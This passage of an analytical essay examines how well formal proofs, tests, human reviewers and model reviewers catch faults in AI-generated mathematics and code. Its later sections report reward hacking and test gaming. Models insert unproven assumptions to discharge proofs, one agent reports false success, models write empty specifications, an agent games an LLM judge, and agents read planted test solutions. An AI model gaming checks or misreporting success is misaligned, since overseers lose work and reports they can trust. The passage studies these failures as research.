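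Bastounis and colleagues object only that nobody has confirmed the prose proof. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". The weaker lemma doesn't undermine the theorem, because the kernel checked that the theorem follows from the Lean lemmas as written, with m + 5.

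The charge about the prose proof seems right to me, but it shows only that the paper still needs ordinary refereeing. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper contains an error. According to the same Hindustan Times article, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean proof is no less valid, but it doesn't verify the prose proof.

OpenAI's code repository describes its contents as formalisations of the "results presented in" the papers, so the formal proofs need not follow the same steps as the papers. A difference in steps matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a fluid can develop a singularity, but more to mathematicians who hope to learn the method from the paper and to future models that train on it.

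The extent of the mismatch is unknown. Bastounis and colleagues show two cases and call the manual comparison delicate and highly time-consuming. They expect substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but they have not examined it carefully.

### An ambiguity that no program can always resolve

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translation, and summarise it by calling faithful automatic formalisation "harder than any computational problem". The theorem starts from an imaginary textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity holds for every number r, but the statement assumes that n exists.

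The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so the set of n without a solution is empty and r is undefined. A plausible Lean translation uses a library function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Lean then takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, and accepts the proof, although the textbook's r doesn't exist.

A perfect translator would refuse this text, so it would need to determine whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that if the equations can have nine or more unknowns besides n, no program can always determine this, even with an imaginary device that could always tell whether a program will halt. With the device, one could test any particular n by checking whether a program that searches for a solution would ever halt. One could then try 0, 1, 2 and so on until some n had no solution, but this search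 never ends if every n has one, and the theorem shows that no other method always works. For more complicated definitions of n, even more powerful imaginary devices are not enough.

The theorem applies to a translator that always answers and is never wrong. It doesn't cover a translator that may answer "I can't tell whether n exists", or one that requires a proof of existence before it translates. Similarly, a user can accept only programs that come with a proof that they halt. The theorem also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, where the paper and the code are both clear but differ. The example is more useful as a warning about default values. In Lean, 1/0 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0, so a formula can look familiar but mean something else.

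### Missing requirements and wrong assumptions in software

Mathematicians often start from a statement that others have studied for decades. In a New York Times article on companies that want to verify the world's software, Cade Metz explains that for software, someone must first write formal specifications of how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

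Some requirements are left out of a specification because they seem obvious. Suppose the specification for a bank transfer requires the sender's balance to fall by the chosen amount, the recipient's balance to rise by the same amount, and all other balances to stay the same. A program can do this for every input and still accept a transfer of −500 euros, which takes 500 euros from the recipient. Proving that the program meets the specification would not reveal the problem.

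Other mistakes are about the conditions in which a program runs. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted table by repeatedly looking at the middle of the remaining range, at position (low + high)/2. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* argues that the method is correct, and it is if whole numbers can be any size. But many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which can't represent anything above 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.5 billion, the sum wraps round to about −1.6 billion, and the program looks at a negative position. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the version in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that this bug had gone unnoticed for about nine years.

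Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked for such gaps in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems for coordinating networked computers, each with machine-checked proofs. By reading code and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

| Where the bugs were | Number |
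|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 |

The proofs seem to have worked, since distributed protocols are notoriously easy to get wrong. Most of the bugs arose because the surrounding code or the operating system did not behave as the proofs assumed. For example, a proof might assume that a restarted server finds everything it had saved to disk. If a crash interrupts the saving, the proof no longer applies. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing the boundaries between verified code and the rest of the system. It could detect 13 of the 16 bugs, so ordinary testing remains useful for verified software.

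### When the model writes the specification

A model can write the specification as well as the artifact, and the risk depends on whether the specification states the final goal or an intermediate step. For its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic had people write only the one-line statement of the goal. Claude agents wrote all the other statements, checked one another's, and proved them. This is safe because Lean's kernel accepts the final theorem only if it follows from the intermediate statements as written, so a misstated lemma either doesn't help prove the theorem or works despite the misstatement.

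Meta's attempt to translate textbooks lacked this protection. Bastounis and colleagues report that in spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Each declaration was supposed to match something in a book, so each was itself a specification, and no final theorem would expose a wrong one. Other AI models did most of the checking that the declarations matched the books.

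Lean users soon objected. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry material and found that the system had apparently proved exactly what was already in Mathlib. These are forum comments on one or two of the 26 books, but they are specific enough to check.

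Even if a model never tries to cheat, weak specifications can be more common among its accepted programs than among all the programs it writes, because they are easier to meet. Suppose a model writes 1,000 specifications, 100 of them too weak, and a program for each. If it can prove 30% of the programs correct when the specification is faithful and 90% when it is weak, a sound checker accepts 270 programs with faithful specifications and 90 with weak ones. A quarter of the accepted programs then have a weak specification, up from a tenth of all the programs. The checker's miss rate is zero measured against the specifications as written, but not measured against what the user wanted.

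### Testing the specification itself

The most direct remedy is for someone who knows the subject to read the statement. A January 2026 discussion (Lean community, 2026) turned to an existing Lean statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, in a repository that Tomas Skrivan remembered as mostly AI-generated. He read the code and concluded that the statement was probably wrong, without anyone having to attempt a proof.

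Reading works less well when the problem is vague. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. This is half of another prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that the roughly million-line Lean formalisation corresponds to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page prose proof, and did not need to, because Lean's kernel checks the formal proof.

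But in a Lean community (2025) discussion, Kevin Buzzard had passed on a view from a talk by Hales that the Yang–Mills problem is not well defined and that, instead, "we'll know a solution when we see it". If so, the physicists had to decide what the problem was before they could compare the code with it, and other experts might have decided differently.

It may also be some time before anyone outside the team checks a specification. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a Navier–Stokes result in which no external force acts on the fluid. Days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported finding nobody outside the team who said they had checked that the result's formal statement matched the real problem.

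A computer can also search for counterexamples. If it tries small values in the faulty Fermat statement, starting from 0, it finds the error at once. It would find nothing wrong with aⁿ + aⁿ ≠ cⁿ, because that statement is true. To expose a weak specification, one has to test it on artifacts it should reject, such as a sorting program that always returns an empty list. Anyone who thought to test the bank's specification with a negative transfer would probably have written the missing requirement already. A tool that makes random changes to a correct program can help. If it deletes the line that refuses negative amounts and the program still passes the check, the specification has a gap.

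Proving known consequences of the definitions tests them. Cârstea and Oksanen wrote a formal statement of a restricted version of the Calderón theorem, in which the body is a ball and the measurements cover its whole surface. They fixed the statement on 8 October, before any AI system began work on the proof, so nobody could adjust it to fit what the system proved. They described the measurements by the least energy that each pattern of surface voltages requires, which avoided a more elaborate definition.

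They also proved the easy converse, that distorting the interior without moving the surface leaves every measurement unchanged. Mathematicians have long known this, so if the definition of the energy or the distortion had been wrong, the proof would probably have failed. But if the definition of a permitted material had accidentally allowed only one material, both the theorem and its converse would have been trivially true. Proving that the definitions cover some interesting examples is a further check against this.

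When two teams formalise the same claim separately, a kernel can check a proof that their statements are equivalent. OpenAI and Anthropic both released formalisations concerning the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that no method can solve every SAT problem much faster than exponential time. Cârstea and Oksanen cite a machine-checked argument from November that relates the two. If two statements are provably equivalent, any mistake in the meaning of one must also be in the other. Two teams are unlikely to make the same typing slip, but it is quite possible that their models learned the same misreading from the same textbooks.

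## Tests, human reviewers and model reviewers

Most code that a model writes comes with neither a formal specification nor a proof. Someone runs tests on it, a colleague may read it, and increasingly another model reads it too. Each of these checks misses some faults, even when nothing pushes the model that wrote the code to hide them. The number missed is hard to measure because unnoticed faults aren't recorded.

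### Tests that reject good fixes, and tests that pass bad ones

For a year and a half, AI companies measured their models' coding ability with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from real open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and writes a change without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The others should pass both before and after the change, to show that it broke nothing else.

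OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the original human repair introduced, so a model that fixes the fault with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the task. One problem's description mentions only a missing root in a modular arithmetic function, but its tests also check two other repairs from the same original change.

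Both flaws reject good work, so they raise the false-rejection rate r and not the miss rate m. The audit was unlikely to find tests that accept bad work, because OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing. Tests that are too weak are harder to notice than tests that are too strict, because they let bad programs pass without producing a failure to investigate.

OpenAI then recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then examined separately. The agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An earlier audit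 of the whole set by one user, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

This time some tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents, and 9.4% according to the engineers. These are shares of tasks, not miss rates. If a model's wrong fixes were spread evenly over the tasks, and the weak tests passed every wrong fix they checked while the other tests passed none, m would be between about 4 and 9%. But weak tests catch some wrong fixes, and the other tests surely miss a few, so the true figure could be lower or higher. The filter also relied partly on records of models failing, which would again tend to reveal strict tests more readily than weak ones.

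The Verified audit also found that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem texts from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task never named, and the model's reasoning trace shows it recalling that parameter from the software's release notes. A remembered repair is still useful to someone who just wants the fault fixed. But a pass rate that includes remembered repairs is a poor guide to how the model will do on a company's private code, which has no published repairs to remember.

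Passing the tests is also a lower standard than the one most projects apply. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of some of these projects to judge fixes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they also rejected some human-written fixes that their projects had accepted. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments, so the result is a poor guide to what current agents could achieve with feedback. It does show that whether a fix counts as good depends on the specification, since all of these fixes passed the tests but only about half were fit to merge.

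### More code and not many more readers

Maintainers can apply the higher standard only if they have time to read. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before anyone merges it. Several groups have measured what happens to these reviews when agents write more of the pull requests.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied records from 2021 to March 2026 for more than 700 software firms with over 700,000 employees. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they worked out when each firm began using coding agents, then compared firms before and after that date with firms that adopted at other times. After adoption, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which firms completed whole features did not change significantly. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports a similar gap among more than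 100,000 developers on GitHub. The cumulative effect of AI tools was to increase commits (saved changes to code) by 180% but software releases by only 30%.

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to reviewing. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that reviewers also wrote 35% more comments per request, and the share of requests they sent back for changes almost doubled.

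It is tempting to conclude from that last figure that agents write worse code. But reviewers send back both the bad changes they catch and the good ones they wrongly object to, so the share they send back is

d(1 − m) + (1 − d)r

Suppose that 10% of changes used to be bad, and that reviewers missed half of the bad ones and objected to 5% of the good ones, so they sent back 9.5% of all changes. If the share of bad changes rose to 31% and the reviewers stayed the same, they would send back 19%. The same would happen if the code were no worse but reviewers objected to 15.5% of good changes. In the first case about 19% of the merged changes are bad, and in the second about 6%. According to TechRadar, Chen and Stratton favour the first explanation, that generated code needs more correction. Review records alone can't establish which explanation is right, because they don't show which of the merged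 changes were bad.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a single company much more closely. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time about 90% of the requests were labeled as written by AI. Output per developer did roughly double. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

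The table applies He and colleagues' percentages to every 100 pull requests in early 2025, which had become 310 by April 2026.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An automated reviewer examined it | 19 | 260 |

People did more reviewing than before and commented on more changes. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold, and the typical reviewer's extra work was mostly approving changes without comment.

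Even so, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not rise. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects never lead to a revert. That warning deserves more weight than it may seem to. Suppose a reviewer who writes comments catches half of the bad changes, and everyone else, including the automated reviewer, catches none. People would then have caught 19.5% of bad changes in early 2025 and 10.5% in April 2026. Human review would have become about half as effective, but the share of bad changes missed would have risen only from 80.5% to 89.5%. If the defect rate before review stayed the same, missed bad changes would rise by a ninth as a share of all pull requests. Other changes in how people work could easily hide a rise that small. On these assumptions, the firm's quality always depended mostly on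 how often the authors, human or not, were right in the first place, and little on its reviewers.

The company is an extreme case, with unlimited AI budgets and a public target. Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects on GitHub and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 points lower for pull requests with such signs, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few very prolific people. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests in its sample that a person wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little previous ownership of the code had theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

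Surveys by companies that sell software tools are much weaker evidence. IT Brew cites one by GitLab in which 85% of 1,528 professionals agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck to reviewing. The survey measures impressions, and GitLab sells a platform that people use for code review. The logs support this impression, so it may well be right, but the survey adds little to them. Caution is sensible even with a company that has good data. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, said in a post about an earlier version of their paper that pull requests were moving through the pipeline faster, but the later version found that they took 49% longer to merge.

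### How many faults a reader finds

Researchers can measure a miss rate directly only in code whose faults they already know. Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security holes. None found all seven, and on average they found between two and three, so a typical reviewer missed about two thirds. More experienced reviewers were not reliably better.

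Adding reviewers helps but, as with any second checker, less than it would if their misses were unrelated. Even if they were unrelated, three reviewers who each had a one-in-three chance of finding a security hole would together miss about 30% of holes, and five would miss 13%. A handful of attentive readers is therefore a weak check for security holes.

How well reviewers find faults also depends heavily on what they are looking for. In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave developers a change to review that contained a vulnerability. Developers asked to pay attention to security were several times as likely to find it as those who reviewed as usual, and adding a checklist did not help further. Human review therefore has no fixed miss rate that a company could look up, because the same person can miss more when approving a change between two meetings than when looking for a specific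 kind of fault.

The faults in these experiments were in the kind of code that people write. Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that generated code is harder to review, and that a programmer working with AI needs to understand the system better than one working without it.

Spinellis argues that people who change unfamiliar code by hand get stuck if they don't understand it, so the work tests their understanding. Someone reviewing a generated change that has already passed the tests gets no such signal, and may approve it wrongly believing that they understand it. They have to judge their own understanding, and Spinellis cites psychological research suggesting that people do this badly. In one well-known experiment, people overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices such as a sewing machine or a can opener. He adds that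 a model produces likely-looking text, so its faulty code looks plausible, while a person's mistake might stand out. People also tend to accept what an automatic system recommends and to overlook what it leaves out, such as a test.

Spinellis offers no new data, and the argument seems stronger in some places than in others. The missing signal is real, and some experimental evidence supports the claim about overconfidence. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2022), participants with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The study used a model from 2022, whose code was much worse than today's. The claim about plausible-looking faults is harder to assess, since current models make fewer mistakes of every kind, and nobody can tell which faults remain from the way a model works.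 A test would have to give reviewers human and generated code with comparable faults, without telling them which was which.

It's also not clear that reviewing requires more understanding than writing. The argument shows that the reviewer needs the same understanding but lacks the usual proof of having it. A reviewer can partly fix this by writing down what the new code should return for three or four awkward inputs and then running it. If a prediction is wrong, either the code is faulty or the reviewer has misunderstood it, and they shouldn't approve the change yet. This takes more time than a silent approval, and the reviewers in He and colleagues' company lacked time.

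### Producing, judging and criticising

Models already read much of the code under review. The company that He and colleagues studied had automated reviews on 84% of its pull requests. Of the firms Chen and Stratton studied, 80% used some form of AI review by March 2026, though agents wrote only 23% of the review comments.

A model can write a program, judge whether a program is right, or point out what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) separated these abilities in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an early study that trained models to critique summaries. A model may be better at judging programs than at writing them, or better at judging them than at explaining their faults. For example, it might give a low score to a sorting program that drops the last entry from long lists, but be unable to identify that fault.

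The second gap matters most to a person who has to decide. A verdict without reasons is only as reliable as the model that gives it, but if a critique names an input on which a program fails, the person can check it by running the program. Saunders and colleagues found that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the measurements suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they could not or did not put into a critique.

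Two years later McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, ran an experiment similar to the seeded ones on human reviewers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded each one. A model trained as a critic caught more of these bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. Today's models are far more capable, so current critics probably catch more bugs and invent fewer.

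The SWE-bench Pro audit offers a more recent comparison, on test suites instead of programs. The agents and the engineers reviewed the same flagged tasks, and when the agents had put a task in a category, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs 74% of the time. The largest difference was over tests that check too little, which the engineers reported more than twice as often as the agents did. OpenAI takes this to mean the agents were conservative. If the engineers were right, the agents missed more than half of the weak tests, even with a researcher supervising them. But nobody knows the true number, so the engineers may have reported too many.

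### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

Testing a model reviewer on inserted bugs measures how well it finds faults that a contractor thought to insert, but the faults that matter are those the generator makes by itself. A reviewer that is the same model as the generator, or was trained on much the same text, may have the same blind spots.

Goel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so they measured how much more often two models agree than one would expect from their accuracy. In its simplest form the measure is

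κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 81% and would choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so the expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.087/0.187, or about 0.46.

Suppose the second model reviews the first by answering each question itself and accepting the answers that match its own. It then misses exactly the wrong answers that it also gives. Of 1,000 questions, the first model gets 100 wrong. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the reviewer gives the same wrong answer to about 3 of those 100, so m is about 3%. In the case with κ at 0.46, the models could reach 90% agreement by sharing 50 wrong answers and both being right on 850 questions, which would make m 50%. The reviewer's accuracy is 90% in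 both cases, so a company that chose it by its benchmark score would see no difference.

Goel and colleagues report that models judging other models gave higher scores to those similar to themselves, which extends the known tendency of models to favour their own output. They also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike. Model reviewers could therefore miss more of the errors that generators make, which could cancel much of the benefit of better generators. Suppose, using invented but not unreasonable numbers, that the defect rate falls from 20% to 5% while the reviewer's miss rate climbs from 20% to 60%. The generator makes a quarter as many errors, but the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted falls only from 4% to 3%.

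The overlap is never complete, and instructions can reduce it. In the Bun port, one copy of Claude that had been told to assume the code was wrong found a memory error that another copy had written. A reviewer that has to produce a failing input is also in a better position than one asked for an opinion, because it has to look at what the code does and can't just judge whether the code looks like something it would have written.

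A user can estimate how often a reviewer misses the generator's own errors by collecting programs that the generator wrote and that later proved faulty, then checking what fraction of them the reviewer passes. This probably underestimates the miss rate, because it includes only faults that somebody eventually noticed, but it is more accurate than testing the reviewer on inserted bugs or another model's code.

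### Research that people can and cannot evaluate

If people one day hand much of AI safety research to models, someone will have to judge papers as well as programs. In December 2022 Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), said he was optimistic partly because evaluation is easier than generation. His examples included games, where spectators can see who is winning without being able to play as well, and academic papers, which reviewers read in hours although the research took months. His plan was to build a model that does alignment research well enough to be useful, have people evaluate its work, and use it to help align stronger models.

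The comparison of hours with months concerns only effort, and reviewers can still miss many errors. Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent test papers with nine major deliberate errors each to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. On the first paper the reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, and short training made little difference. A paper with nine major errors is easier to reject than a paper with one, so a journal will accept a smaller share of bad papers than the share of errors its reviewers miss. But a reviewer who misses 70% of major errors will often miss the one that makes a result wrong. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about accepting 23% of them.

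Leike acknowledged that reviewing academic papers is notoriously difficult but still thought it much easier than producing them. That seems right for most papers, though whether it is enough depends on what happens after the review. In an essay on automating alignment research, from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluation that focuses on an output from evaluation that focuses on the process that produced it. For a string theory textbook, the first means checking the equations and the second means asking who wrote it and how. Most real evaluation does some of both.

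Carlsmith argues that reviewing research by an AI differs from reviewing research by a person. A scientist who reviews a colleague's work usually has good reason to think that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. That evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so reviewers have to rely more on the output itself. Anyone who thinks that people could solve the alignment problem on their own must think that people can recognise each other's good work, but that doesn't settle whether they would recognise a model's.

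Carlsmith thinks how far people can rely on checking the output depends on the kind of research. The easiest tasks to check are those with a measurable score to improve, such as making a program run faster. The next easiest is what he calls normal science, where people can run experiments and see whether predictions hold. Humanity has a good record of evaluating that kind of work, and he thinks a lot of alignment research belongs to it. Conceptual research is the hardest to check because there is little to test it against. For example, people evaluating an argument about how a future system would behave once it could deceive its overseers may have no such system to experiment on. They can only think about the argument, which Carlsmith calls "a comparatively underpowered mode of evaluation". People also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

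The BMJ result fits this ordering because medicine does not depend on a single reader catching every error. Other groups can repeat a trial and get a different answer. Researchers can check an AI system's claim that some method makes a model more honest in the same way, if they have the computing power to rerun the experiment and the experiment measures honesty. A purely conceptual argument has no experiment to rerun, so there is no such second check on the errors readers miss. Nobody can measure how many they miss by planting errors, either, unless people already agree on what counts as an error.

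Carlsmith therefore proposes that people first automate empirical research, which they can evaluate, then use a great deal of it to test and improve evaluation methods, and only then rely on AI for conceptual work. The plan depends on whether methods that work on questions with known answers also work on questions without them. A model reviewer that finds 95% of the flaws in experimental papers may do much worse on philosophical arguments, and the only direct check would be the human judgement it was supposed to improve on.

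## Generators that learn to pass the check

Researchers usually measure a checker's miss rate on faults produced without regard to that checker, such as bugs that contractors planted. A generator that can keep trying until it passes, or whose training rewards it for passing, leaves a different mix of faults, so the measured rate no longer applies.

### Retrying, feedback and training

Suppose a user gives a model 1,000 programming tasks. On 800 of them, it writes a correct program 90% of the time, and it never solves the other 200. The tests accept 5% of wrong programs and reject 10% of correct ones. With one attempt per task, the tests accept 662 programs, of which 14 (about 2%) are wrong. If the model instead retries each task from scratch until a program passes, the tests accept 1,000 programs, of which about 205 are wrong.

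The tests are as good as before, and each attempt is independent of the last. But the model makes about twenty attempts, on average, at each task it can't do before a wrong program passes. More computing power doesn't help, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites 2024 work by Stroebl and colleagues on this limit. Limiting the number of attempts does help. With at most three per task, about 4% of the accepted programs are wrong, and the user loses only about five of the 800 easy tasks.

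Coding agents usually retry with feedback, so their attempts aren't independent. The error message shows which test failed, and the model changes the program accordingly. Suppose the tests catch 95 of 100 wrong first drafts. The model properly repairs 85 of those, and in the other 10 it only adds a special case for the list named in the error message. All 100 programs now pass, and 15 of them are still wrong. The feedback helped, since all 100 were wrong at first, but 15 is three times the number you would expect from a 5% miss rate. Running the same tests again wouldn't find those 15, because they all pass.

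Training on the verdict changes the generator itself, while retrying affects only one task at a time. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each task and a program scores them. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like those that scored above the group's average more likely, including on tasks it wasn't trained on.

A toy calculation shows what this can do. Suppose that 90% of a model's sorting programs are correct, 9.5% fail on ordinary lists and 0.5% fail only on very long lists. A tenth of the correct programs run out of time, but the shortcut behind the long-list fault makes those programs fast, so they always pass. If each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of program by its pass rate p and rescales the total to 100%, then after n rounds

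share after n rounds ∝ starting share × pⁿ

The programs that fail on ordinary lists disappear in the first round, and the defect rate drops from 10% to 0.6%. But the ratio of programs with the long-list fault to correct programs grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each round, and after fifty rounds 52% of the programs have the fault. The pass rate has risen from 81.5% to 95%, so anyone watching it would think the training was going well. If the tests had never rejected a correct program, correct programs and those with the long-list fault would have earned the same reward, and the share of wrong programs would have stayed at about 0.6%.

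Real training is much messier than this, but the calculation doesn't depend on the model's goals or knowledge. It requires only that a wrong answer earn more reward than a right one, even if the model has no intent to deceive. If the checker is sound, wrong answers earn no reward, and neither retrying nor training can get one accepted.

### Training on a check with known flaws

Normally nobody can observe this drift directly, because training would use the true score if it were available. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where the true score is available. A model has to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action by naming which of ten features of the situation, such as the tool or the user's role, determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a computer can work out exactly which features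 count in each. The researchers trained small models on seven deliberately flawed verifiers and recorded the true score alongside the verifier's score.

One of these verifiers rewards an explanation if the features it names are enough to determine the decision, but does not penalize unnecessary ones. After 150 training steps, the model scored 0.940 on this verifier, while its true score on unseen policies had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. A typical explanation from late in training names eight features when three would be enough. With the exact score as the reward, the same training raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

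A verifier that checked only the decision, not the reasons, gave every answer full marks almost immediately, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing. Random verifier errors diluted the training signal. A verifier that couldn't distinguish between closely related features did no harm.

Arunkumar and colleagues also measured each verifier's selection error before training, meaning the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. It was 0.208 for the verifier that ignores superfluous features and 0.308 for one that misreads each feature at random 30% of the time. The random verifier makes more mistakes, but they don't favour any particular behaviour, while the other verifier always rewards naming more features. A verifier's overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of what training on it will do. In replications with other models and settings, training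 on the verifier that ignores superfluous features always did damage, but the amount varied in ways the researchers could not explain.

Zhang studied flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python exercises, once with each exercise's own tests (about three) and once with about a hundred generated tests per exercise. The smaller test sets rewarded 2,821 programs that the larger ones rejected, and Zhang confirmed real bugs in about 48% of these. Yet on new exercises, the model trained with the smaller sets scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than the other. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward didn't grow over 400 training steps, and the model had written the same wrong answers before any training.

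The two results seem compatible. Naming every feature raises the score on every policy, so training can reinforce the same trick throughout. A weak test in Zhang's exercises lets through particular wrong programs on one exercise, where a correct program scores just as well. A general trick might still emerge with larger models or longer training.

### Proof checkers and judges as the reward

Program verifiers such as Verus and Dafny let a programmer insert an assumption, a statement that the tool accepts without proof. Assumptions are useful placeholders in unfinished work, but anything follows from a false one, so a model can use it to satisfy every remaining proof obligation.

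Philipp collects several cases. The model in AlphaVerus, a pipeline for generating verified Rust, learned to do this when no filter stopped it. A filter in a similar system, AutoVerus, rejected 12% of the proof candidates as unsafe. In one of Philipp's own industrial projects, a coding agent used an assumption to silence proof obligations it could not meet, then reported success.

Models that write specifications can pass the check by writing ones that require nothing. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that during training, an empty specification that the verifier accepts can score higher than a meaningful one that fails, so the model settles on empty ones and may need many updates to return to meaningful ones. SpecRL therefore gives no reward for an empty specification, an inserted assumption or a change to the original program.

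Such rules deal only with the tricks their designers thought of. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), models trained with Dafny's verdict as the reward earned full reward on problems whose specifications were too loose to require the intended algorithm. In another problem, the model could see a helper function that already computed the answer, and it returned that function's result. Each time, the code met the specification Dafny was given, so the verdict was correct.

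A generator has more ways to exploit a check when the judge is a model. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent trained with a verifier that was partly a language model. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code-like text, which led the judge to accept wrong actions. Adding a check on message style stopped this, at least in the follow-up experiments.

### How often models game tests

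Gaming is hard to count because somebody has to recognise it. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) avoid this problem in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* by planting opportunities to cheat. For each of 89 command-line tasks, they put the reference solution and tests in a folder the agent could reach, and software logged every access. They ran five frontier models with no warning, then with four increasingly specific warnings. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened a planted file.

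| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended ways to solve this" | "There may be an information leak" | "Don't access solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
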